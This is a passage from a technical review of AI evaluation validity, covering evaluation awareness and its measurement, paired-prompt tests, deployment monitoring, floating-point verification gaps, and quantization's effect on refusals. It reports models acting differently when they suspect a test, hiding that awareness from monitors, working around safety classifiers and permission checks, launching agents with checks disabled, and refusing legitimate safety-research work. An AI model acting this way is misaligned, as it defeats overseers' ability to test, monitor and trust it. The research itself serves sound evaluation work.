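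Santos-Grueiro uses the term "indistinguishability set" for all the hypotheses that give the same distribution of test data. Passing the test shows at most that the agent belongs to such a set. For the example assistant, the set could include one version that always obeys NRW and another that obeys it only when z suggests a test.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ. If the agent's actions depend on the setting only through what it observes, then

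V ≤ √(2 · I),

where V is the largest possible difference, between testing and use, in the probability of any set of actions, and I is the information that the agent's observations carry about which setting it is in, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the observations carry no information, behaviour can't differ. But the formula is demanding. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, I must be no more than 0.00005 nats.

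### A language model with a switch

To show that such policies exist in language models, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples. Each prompt came from a public safety dataset and appeared with two preambles. The correct output was a label meaning "refuse" when the preamble announced an evaluation and a label meaning "comply" when it announced deployment. Santos-Grueiro trained the model to output only these labels, so the experiment did not depend on harmful text.

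On new prompts with the original preambles, the model gave the intended label every time. A tester who always used the evaluation preamble would have seen a model that refuses everything. Santos-Grueiro then reworded the preambles while keeping their meaning:

| Meaning of the reworded preamble | "Refuse" | "Comply" | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

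The paper combines both rows into one success rate, 15.9%, and subtracts it from 100% to get a "policy risk gap" of 0.84. The combined rate is misleading because the model gave the intended label in 32% of evaluation cases but in less than 0.1% of deployment cases. Most failures were outputs with neither label. When the model did give a label, it was "refuse" in 959 of 960 cases. The gap therefore measures how much the switch depends on exact wording, not how often the model would act differently in use. A tester who tried only reworded preambles would have seen the "comply" label once in 2,880 attempts.

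### How much of this is the ordinary problem of induction?

Most of the theorem is the familiar point that finite observations don't determine what happens elsewhere. The third assumption is that two hypotheses agree on everything the tester observes and disagree on something else, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. The proof also works without z. The conclusion holds for the earlier assistant that breaks NRW only after opening a "Legal" folder, even though its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it is being tested.

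The signal matters because random sampling, the usual remedy for gaps in testing, does not correct for it. A vendor worried about untested folders can draw test sessions at random from real requests. If 1% of real sessions open the "Legal" folder, 3,000 random sessions will include about 30 that do, and the vendor will find the problem without having suspected it. But if the assistant responds to signs of a test, the vendor could replay real requests word for word and still measure the wrong rate, because something about the replay might give the test away. If the signal is always present in tests and always absent in use, then w, the share of real use that the tests leave out in the earlier formula for incomplete coverage, is 100%.

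The error is also more likely to make the model look better than it is, whereas a gap in coverage can hide unusually good behaviour as easily as bad. Developers train models to behave well on prompts that often resemble their tests, so a model that behaves differently in tests and in deployment will probably behave better in the tests.

One objection is that training tends to find simple policies, and a policy with a hidden switch is more complicated than one without. Santos-Grueiro replies that a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning was enough to produce the switch in Llama. That reply is only partly convincing, because the training examples explicitly rewarded the switch. The experiment shows that a model can easily learn such a policy, but we still have to measure how often models learn one when training doesn't explicitly reward it.

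### What models recognise and what they mention

A researcher can look for evaluation awareness by checking whether a model mentions unprompted that it might be being tested, or by asking it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, did both at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They placed models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% respectively. GPT-5 never did, but this is much weaker evidence because Souly and colleagues had no access to its full reasoning.

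A model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute later compared Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

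Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models mention with what their activations contain. Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. The researchers averaged the difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They then scored other prompts along the direction of that average difference. In every model, the score at the best layer separated ordinary conversations from prompts in the MASK honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7. The AUC is the probability that the score ranks a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, in the right order, so 0.5 is chance.

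But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the MASK prompts contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested. The internal score barely predicted which responses did contain such signs, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model and layer, about what random directions produced. Models may often recognise tests without mentioning them. The direction may also partly measure something else, since benchmark prompts differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject as well as purpose.

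To settle such questions, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have some property so that researchers can study it. (An early example is the "sleeper agents" of 2024, whose deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training.) The team trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep the sign in its answers but mention neither the sign nor the evaluation in its reasoning. The table shows how often the sign appeared when the system prompt identified the model as one of this family.

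| Prompts | No other instruction | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not an evaluation | Activations steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

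The sign clearly depends on what the model is told about evaluation. When the model is told nothing about it, the sign depends mostly on the format of the question, so the model rarely marks a harmful request as a test. In simulated office work that tempts a model to misbehave, the sign stayed below 1% even when the system prompt announced an evaluation, so it is not a reliable label for agents.

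Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared, using three kinds of tool that others had proposed for detecting hidden awareness. Across four benchmarks, the best linear probe, a simple score like the one Heidari and colleagues used, had a median AUC of 0.66. For the other two kinds, the best results were 0.72 for a method that translates activations into words and 0.63 for a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They built all three on the original Qwen model rather than the one with extra training, and this may have made the task harder. Even so, a developer who finds no internal sign of awareness with these tools can't conclude that there is none.

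### What developers report

In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three scenarios meant to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic explained in the system card, quoted by Willison (2025), that the model had often mentioned being tested in all three, and that the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations.

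The problem has continued in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. The card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, describes the model's awareness of being tested as significant and not always put into words, as Anthropic had also found with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning text contains. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This control also makes the rate at which the model mentions tests a less reliable measure of its awareness.

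*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic obtained the newest figures, which are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal evidence of evaluation awareness was connected to what the model did. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If the measurement is accurate, awareness influenced the model's actions in those transcripts, but cheema points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. A model that suspects a test could receive a 6 either for double-checking its work or for hiding a harmful plan.

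Heidari and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have also reported evaluation awareness in their own models. Some system cards, including OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, report how often the model mentions being tested. Donnelly and colleagues regard this rate as a lower bound on awareness.

In a 2026 system card cited by Heidari and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed that one outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment. The model mentioned being evaluated so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. A clean result could have come from either a well-behaved model or one that behaves well only in tests, so it was reasonable not to base an assessment on one. Failures would still have been informative, because the model would have misbehaved even though it recognised the test.

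### Paired prompts that differ only in test cues

The most direct check is to give the system the same task with and without a sign that it is being tested, then compare its behaviour. This is a statistical version of the earlier claim about pairs of traces. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran this check on Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a test environment that offers the model a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the sign, and in 7% when the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" was added. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

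This effect is large. It was measured in the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). cheema found that the system card lacked this kind of estimate. However, peralice chose one environment in which the model was already known to cheat, and calls the work very tentative. The added line could also work as a hint to behave well, whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A third version of the prompt that asks for good conduct without mentioning a benchmark would help to separate the two explanations.

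For the example assistant, the vendor could proceed as follows:

1. Choose tasks in which the assistant could break NRW, and decide in advance which differences in behaviour count.
2. Write two versions of each task that differ only in cues, such as an invented company name or a preamble about evaluation. Add a control version with a neutral change of similar length.
3. Ask separate copies of the assistant whether each version looks like a test, to check that the cues change what it recognises.
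4. Run the versions in random order on the same build with the same settings, and have the judge score them without knowing which version produced each result.

The third step matters because a cue may not change whether the model recognises a test. When Donnelly and colleagues told their model that it was deployed, the section sign still appeared on 98.3% of the MMLU questions. If the model classifies both versions as tests, the same behaviour in both is no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

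The number of runs depends on the difference the vendor wants to detect. Suppose the assistant breaks NRW in 1% of sessions with the cues and 3% without them. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed in each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the test's power). With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.03, the result is about 765 runs per version, or 1,530 in total. The vendor would expect about 8 violations with the cues and 23 without them. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% would take about 7,800 runs per version. Detecting an effect as large as the one in Fable 5.2 would take about 32 runs per version.

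These figures treat all runs as independent. If the vendor runs each task once in each version, it can compare the results task by task, which may need fewer runs. For example, if every task that fails with the cues also fails without them, about 390 pairs of runs are enough to tell a 1% failure rate from a 3% one.

Suppose the vendor runs 765 sessions per version and finds 8 violations in each. The 95% interval for the difference extends about one percentage point either side of zero. The result therefore supports the claim that these cues change the violation rate on these tasks by no more than about one point, but the rate without the cues could still be twice the rate with them. The test also doesn't cover cues that the vendor didn't vary, and the assistant might respond to exactly those. Santos-Grueiro's original preamble wording revealed the second policy in the Llama model every time,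 but the reworded preambles almost never did.

### Scenarios rebuilt from real use

Testers can also try to remove all cues instead of adding them. Souly and colleagues began with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. Petri often produced unrealistic details, such as suspiciously convenient tools. To make it more realistic, they inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to the company's servers, and copied its tools and how it manages context.

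They then used logs of the institute's own work with Claude Code to check for realism. A language model summarised each logged session as a task, and the simulator ran those tasks again. This gave them real and simulated transcripts of similar work. When they showed models one of each and asked which came from an evaluation, the best model, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. (An accuracy far below 50% would not be reassuring, because a model that consistently picks the wrong transcript is still telling them apart.)

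Even 62% accuracy allows a sizeable difference in behaviour. If A is the highest accuracy any judge could reach on such pairs, the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most 2A − 1, which is 24 percentage points when A = 62%. The true limit could be higher, because a model's answer to a direct question may not use everything its network can detect.

The models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests much more easily, often because the work was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, as opposed to awareness caused by an unrealistic environment. More realistic tools can't remove it, because the request itself looks like a test. It would matter less if real users made the same requests as often as tests do, but developers most want to test situations that are rare or have never occurred.

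An automated judge flagged a few transcripts for sabotage, and people who read a sample of them found only false positives. The strength of this evidence depends on the scenario. On tasks rebuilt from logs, where the models could barely recognise the simulation, the absence of violations would be fairly good evidence about the same tasks in real use. On the sabotage tasks, it shows only that the models didn't sabotage research when they had reason to suspect a test. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

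The amount of test awareness that testers measure also depends on which conversations they count. In Petri, the model that runs the test can rewind a conversation and try again if the tested model refuses or mentions an evaluation. The final version then contains fewer signs of awareness than the whole attempt, so Souly and colleagues also report averages over every version.

### Comparison with deployment logs

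Using logs of real sessions avoids the problem of making tests realistic. For the example assistant, the company can record every file read and message request, apply NRW to the records, and compare the violation rate with the rate in tests of similar tasks. The tasks need to be similar because real sessions may contain far more easy work than the tests do, and a lower violation rate in the logs could then hide worse behaviour on difficult tasks.

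Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, but the share of sessions affected could be higher, since one session can contain hundreds of responses. Anthropic describes the cases as attempts to complete the user's task rather than to pursue an independent goal. It found no deliberate underperformance or long-term strategic deception.

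Researchers can also use logs to confirm test results. In the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that it considered inappropriate. Souly and colleagues then saw the same behaviour in their own work, when the model refused to format text describing the scenarios. This was one of only two such incidents, but it is evidence that the refusals were not just a reaction to artificial tests.

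If the logs contain no violations, the zero-failure bound applies directly to real use. For example, 100,000 independent sessions without a violation give a 95% upper limit of 0.003% on the violation rate for similar sessions, provided the monitor would have detected any violation. The limit covers only the kinds of things users asked for, so logs from an office would not reveal a model that misbehaves only when given control of a power station. A model could also notice the monitoring and behave differently because of it. The company can collect this evidence only once people are using the assistant, so it makes sense to start with a small group and the gate switched on.

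### Suppressing awareness

A developer with access to a model's activations can try to make the model treat a test as real use, to see whether its behaviour gets worse. The usual method is steering, in which the developer finds a direction in activation space that separates test-like from deployment-like prompts, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs.

In 2025, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against awareness of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports that this made the model more likely, in some cases, to take misaligned actions in honeypot scenarios. The simplest explanation is that recognising the tests had improved the model's behaviour in them. But steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to tests. Heidari and colleagues' method, at some strengths,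 caused Qwen3-32B to return empty responses. A developer should therefore repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size and check that the steered model can still do ordinary work.

Heidari and colleagues showed that steering can change what models say about being tested. Steering activations towards evaluation raised the average score for signs of test awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. Steering the other way had little effect because the models rarely mentioned tests even without steering. Mentions are therefore a poor way to check whether suppressing test awareness has worked.

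Donnelly and colleagues' section sign is a better check, and it shows that suppression can fail. Steering towards deployment nearly eliminated the sign on harmful requests but left it on 90.6% of exam questions. Simply telling the model that the interaction was not an evaluation reduced that figure to 0.1%. If a developer had steered the model on exam questions and found no change in behaviour, the most likely reason would have been that the model still recognised the test.

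A null result is stronger evidence when the developer can show that steering reduced the model's recognition that it was being tested. The result then suggests that the recognition that steering removed wasn't responsible for the model's good behaviour on those tasks. Published results differ on how often such recognition is responsible. Among the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review, one found that steering awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models, while another found that adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. A developer therefore has to repeat the experiment on its own model. Even then, users will not receive the steered model, so its violation rate is not an estimate of the rate for the model they will use.

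## Checking the deployed copy against the model that was evaluated

Suppose the vendor tested its model at full precision, but the company runs the assistant on a 4-bit copy made by a third party. More tests of the original provide no direct evidence about the copy. The gate still enforces NRW, because its proof holds for any network, but whether the assistant refuses harmful requests depends on the network the company runs.

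### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer stores a floating-point number as a whole number with a limited number of binary digits, multiplied by a power of two. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. Just above 2^24, single-precision numbers are 2 apart, so there is no exact way to store 2^24 + 1, and the usual rule rounds it to 2^24. Computed from left to right,

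2^24 + 1 − 2^24

is therefore 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Changing the order to 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both.

A neural network computes long sums, and the order in which a chip adds the terms depends on how the software divides up the work. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a server processes several requests together in a batch, and that requests join and leave between steps. A change in the batch can change the order of addition, so on a shared server, other people's requests can slightly change the numbers computed for the same token. The same prompt can then lead to different text even with a fixed random seed. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the rest of the batch can also affect which parts process a token.

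*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this batch dependence from run-to-run variation, where the same input in the same batch gives different results. A tester who repeats a prompt on an idle server and gets the same answer every time could still get a different answer when the server is busy.

Rounding can also invalidate general facts that a proof might rely on. In exact arithmetic, the softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes decreases.

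### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Verifiers for neural networks often try to prove that no small change to an image can change how a classifier labels it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that such proofs concern the wrong network. Let f(x) be the network's output in exact arithmetic, adjusted so that the label stays the same when every component of f(x) is at least 0. Let r(x, E) be the set of outputs that the network can produce in a deployment environment E, which includes the number format, the hardware and the possible orders of addition. For a region D of inputs:

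- A verifier is theoretically sound if, whenever it reports success, f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D.
- It is practically sound if, whenever it reports success, z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x, E) and every x in D that the computer can represent.

Theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, because the deployed network's possible outputs, r(x, E), can include values that differ from the exact network's output, f(x).

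Many verifiers run in floating point and account for rounding by computing an interval for each sum. They round the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact answer, but it may not contain the answer the deployed system computes. Take the sum 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 in single precision. If the verifier adds from left to right, every intermediate result is exact and the interval contains only the correct answer, 2. But a chip that first adds 1 to 2^24 gets 2^24, gets 2^24 again after adding the other 1, and ends with 0 after subtracting 2^24. Szász and colleagues prove that if an environment allows every order of addition, there are always sums for which an interval computed in one order does not contain a result that another order produces.

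To test real verifiers, they altered a small handwritten-digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of its additions. In environments that triggered the altered behaviour, its accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. With one version, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 on the same GPU switched between the normal and altered behaviour. They ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. "Found" means that the verifier refused to certify any of the images.

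| Verifiers | Depends on precision | Depends on order, easy to detect | Depends on order, harder | Depends on order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |

Szász and colleagues attribute those verifiers' successes on the harder version to luck, since nothing in their methods guarantees success. None of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered the hardest version. They argue that a verifier should still catch it, because listing every order of addition that a complex system might use is very hard.

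These networks were deliberately constructed, so the experiment doesn't show that rounding makes ordinary networks unsafe. For an ordinary network, a safety margin may be enough. If a proof shows that f(x) ≥ m, and the deployed output never differs from f(x) by more than d, then the deployed output is at least m − d. But someone has to prove the bound d for that network and environment. In the altered networks, a small rounding difference determines the output, so no useful bound exists.

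### Closing the gap for proofs

Fixed-point arithmetic makes a sum independent of the order in which its terms are added. It stores every number as a whole multiple of one fixed step, and adding whole numbers is exact unless the total becomes too large to store. The remaining rounding errors have known limits, so Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification.

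Alternatively, the verifier can analyse the deployed computation. If the environment always adds numbers in the same order, and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules, its intervals are practically sound. If the order varies, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, a problem Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard (roughly, no efficient method works in every case). *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* studies whether ordinary software verifiers can check the network's code directly, and notes that earlier attempts gave mixed results.

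Both approaches are easier if inference is deterministic. Batch-invariant routines give the same result for a token whatever else is in the batch. According to *DiFR*, He and Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that these routines remove much of the variation on fixed hardware, but real services often mix several types of GPU and software. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the routines alone aren't enough, because the scheduler and the cache determine their input.

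Determinism can also slow inference. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request out of 11 required deterministic output, which forced the whole batch through slower routines and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* proposes a faster method based on padding. Most of the routines it examined give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape, so padding batches to a fixed shape is often enough.

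With deterministic inference, a tester who uses the same software and hardware as the deployment can test exactly the function that users will get. But deterministic inference does not make a 4-bit copy behave like the original. Large language models also usually have only test results, with no proof that could carry over to the copy, so the developer has to compare how the two builds behave.

### What quantization changes

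A common 4-bit quantization method divides the weights into groups of 64 and replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values between the group's lowest and highest weights. For example, if a group's weights range from −0.30 to 0.45, the permitted values are 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.11 becomes 0.10 and the largest error is 0.025. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the largest error is 17 times smaller. If each group also stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, the 4-bit version uses 4.5 bits per weight.

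The error from quantization is the same on every run, unlike the effects of batching. If the sampler always picks the most likely token, the slight changes in probability matter only where the top two tokens are almost tied. But once one token differs, the rest of the reply can differ too. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) finds a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the labels that quantization changes are concentrated among the images that were hardest for the original model to classify.

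The earlier bound on the effect of small errors at each step helps little here, because it requires knowing the largest error over all possible texts.

### A paired comparison with an 8-bit control

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) demonstrates a good way to compare builds. Kaya gave the same prompts to the original 16-bit versions of three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and to quantized copies, always picking the most likely token. In the "free start" test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts set aside for this purpose. In the "forced start" test, they received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already in place. Refusal depends heavily on how a reply begins, so this tests how easily an attacker can bypass it. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt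 asked.

Before looking at the 4-bit copies, Kaya measured how often the labels change when they shouldn't. Rerunning the same weights gave identical text every time in the two models checked. An 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B predicted text almost exactly as well as the original. But on forced-start prompts, its replies matched the original's only 8% of the time, and the judge's label changed 9.6% of the time.

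Many changed labels need not mean a changed rate. Suppose that, out of n prompts, b lead to a harmful reply only from the original and c only from the copy. Then

share of labels that change = (b + c)/n

change in the harmful rate = (c − b)/n.

For the 8-bit copy, about 54 labels changed, roughly 29 towards harm and 25 away from it, so the harmful rate rose by only 0.7 percentage points. The confidence interval for this change included zero. Many of the forced-start replies are borderline between complying and refusing, so almost any disturbance flips some labels in each direction.

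Labels can change even when the weights are the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested refusals with several random seeds and temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

The McNemar test uses only the prompts whose labels changed. If quantization has no overall effect, each of these is equally likely to have changed in either direction. In the free-start test, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreaks and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. Of the 67 prompts whose labels changed, only the original complied on 54 and only the copy on 13. If quantization had no overall effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in two million tests. The 8-bit copy's rate changed by only 1.3 points, and the interval for that change included zero.

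The table shows the changes in percentage points, where a positive number means more harmful or compliant replies. Only the two in bold were statistically significant.

| Model | 8-bit, forced start | 4-bit, forced start | 4-bit, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | **+6.2** | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | **−10.3** |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Quantization made one model more harmful in one test and a second model less compliant in another. A developer who ran only the free-start test would have missed the change in Qwen2.5-3B.

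The size of that change is uncertain. Kaya also labelled a sample of replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced them, and estimated an increase of 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the difference between Kaya's labels and the judge's comes from replies that reached the 128-token limit just after they had begun to comply, which Kaya tended to count as harmful and the judge did not.

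Llama's lower compliance after quantization may reflect more caution about requests written in the style of a jailbreak rather than greater safety. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the benign requests written in that style, although this result was exploratory.

### Random changes of the same size

A 4-bit copy is only one of many ways to disturb a model's weights by the same amount. Perhaps any disturbance of that size would make Llama refuse more and Qwen comply more. To find out, Kaya subtracted the original weights W from the quantized ones to get the rounding error E, and then built several artificial copies:

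- W − E, which reverses the error.
- Three copies with the errors shuffled within each group of 64 weights.
- Three copies with random noise in place of the error.
- W + E/2 and W + 2E, which halve and double the error.

Kaya scaled the noise so that each row of weights changed by as much as in the real 4-bit copy. If only the size of the change mattered, the shuffled and noisy copies should have behaved like the 4-bit one.

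On average they did not, with mean changes of +0.4 points for Qwen in the forced-start test and −1.1 for Llama in the free-start test, and both intervals included zero. Reversing the error reversed the sign of the estimated change in both models, though neither reversed change was significant alone. Between these extremes, the change in behaviour grew roughly in proportion to the amount of real error added. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors.

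The evidence is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. The rate changed by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points in Llama's three shuffled copies, an average of almost half the effect of real quantization, and by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8 points in its three noisy copies. Six random copies give only a rough idea of what random disturbances do, and some of them moved the rate by more than half as much as real quantization did.

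The paired test is enough to detect a change, so a vendor can use it alone to decide whether to release a build. The artificial copies help explain a change. The vendor should take the same precautions as when comparing prompts with and without test cues, and add an 8-bit copy as a control. It should also record the quantization method, group size, software versions, hardware and sampling settings, since the result applies only to that combination.

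The number of prompts depends on how many labels change. If a share v of labels changes and the vendor wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of s in the rate, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96·√v + 0.84·√(v − s²))² / s².

With v = 17%, about the level in the Llama test, the vendor needs about 530 prompts to detect a change of 5 points and about 3,300 to detect 2 points. A test that shows no significant change may be too small to detect one. Kaya treats two builds as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the change lies entirely within 5 points of zero.

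A margin of 5 percentage points is too wide for rare violations. If the original model breaks a rule in 0.1% of sessions, a copy that breaks it in 2% would pass. To support a claim about rare violations, the vendor has to repeat the random trials on the deployed build and calculate a new upper limit on the violation rate.

### Why audits disagree

Other audits of quantization reach different conclusions. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that every method it tested made models less safe. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports that Prasad and Pal (2026) found that standard 4-bit quantization had little effect on most models' safety. These results can all be correct, because "4-bit quantization" covers many different changes to different models.

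Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, gave 1,067 difficult safety questions to quantized copies of two models. The table shows the percentage of replies that a language model judged safe.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
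| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Someone who audited only one of the two models would have chosen a method that was not the safest for the other.

Even tests of the same model and quantization method can give different results. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of models and number formats. Copies of Llama-3.2-3B made with AWQ and GPTQ, another common 4-bit method, refused 22.7 and 20.9 points fewer harmful requests than the original. In Kaya's tests, an AWQ copy of the same model showed no significant change, and a GPTQ copy complied with 5.2 points fewer jailbreaks. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks, and they tested different copies with different judges. Nobody has changed these factors one at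 a time, so it isn't clear which accounts for the gap. Their results are closer for Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for running models on personal computers. Kadadekar's judged refusal rates changed by no more than 3 points for any Q4_K_M copy, and Kaya found no significant change in either of the two tested.

Some quantization methods also train the model, which can do more damage than rounding. Chen and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 0.3% of requests. Quantizing it to 4 bits with QLoRA, which includes fine-tuning, raised this to 42.3% even with ten harmless training examples, and to 85.3% with ten harmful ones. They tested AWQ, which involves no such training, under a sampling setting that weakens refusal. Under that setting, the rate rose from 29.8% before quantization to 42.4% at 4 bits and 39.1% at 8 bits. Comparing the AWQ figures with 0.3% would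 be misleading, because the change in sampling alone accounts for most of that difference.

Measurement errors can also look like effects of quantization. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) report in *Jagged Robustness* that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 77.6% of unsafe requests, up from 56.7% for the original. But 42% of the copy's replies were incoherent, compared with 3% of the original's, and a judge may count rambling text as fulfilment if it contains no refusal. The 4-bit copy of the larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent and went along with deceptive requests 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7%, which is better evidence of a real change. It also fulfilled more unsafe requests, but the difference was only 13 prompts out of 300, and we can't tell whether this is more than chance without knowing how many labels changed in each direction.

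Abbas and colleagues studied such errors in eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. A common way to detect refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". On a hand-labelled sample weighted towards hard cases, this kind of detector found only a third of the refusals, partly because one family of models used a curly apostrophe that the search didn't match. Such errors do little harm to a comparison if they affect both builds equally, but if quantization changes how a model words its refusals, the detector can report a change in safety when there is none. With an improved detector, refusals fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. After using human labels to correct for the remaining errors, Abbas and colleagues estimated that refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful replies rose by 2.6.

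That estimate assumes that, among replies the detector labels the same way, the same share is actually harmful in both builds. If that share were 2.6 points lower in the 4-bit build for each label, the estimated rise would disappear. The human sample was too small to rule out a difference of that size.

An 8-bit copy is not always a neutral control either. LLM.int8(), a widely used 8-bit method, rounds the activations as well as the weights. Abbas and colleagues ran SmolLM2-1.7B on 520 harmful requests in two orders, so that different requests shared a batch. At 16 bits, 92% of the replies were identical in the two runs, but with LLM.int8() only 4% were. Refusal labels changed on 35 prompts, almost evenly in both directions. In both runs, though, the 8-bit copy refused 9 to 10 percentage points more often than the 16-bit model, a real change that would have made it a poor control. Weight-only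 8-bit copies, like Kaya's, seem to be safer controls, but a vendor should check that the control's refusal rate still matches the 16-bit model's.

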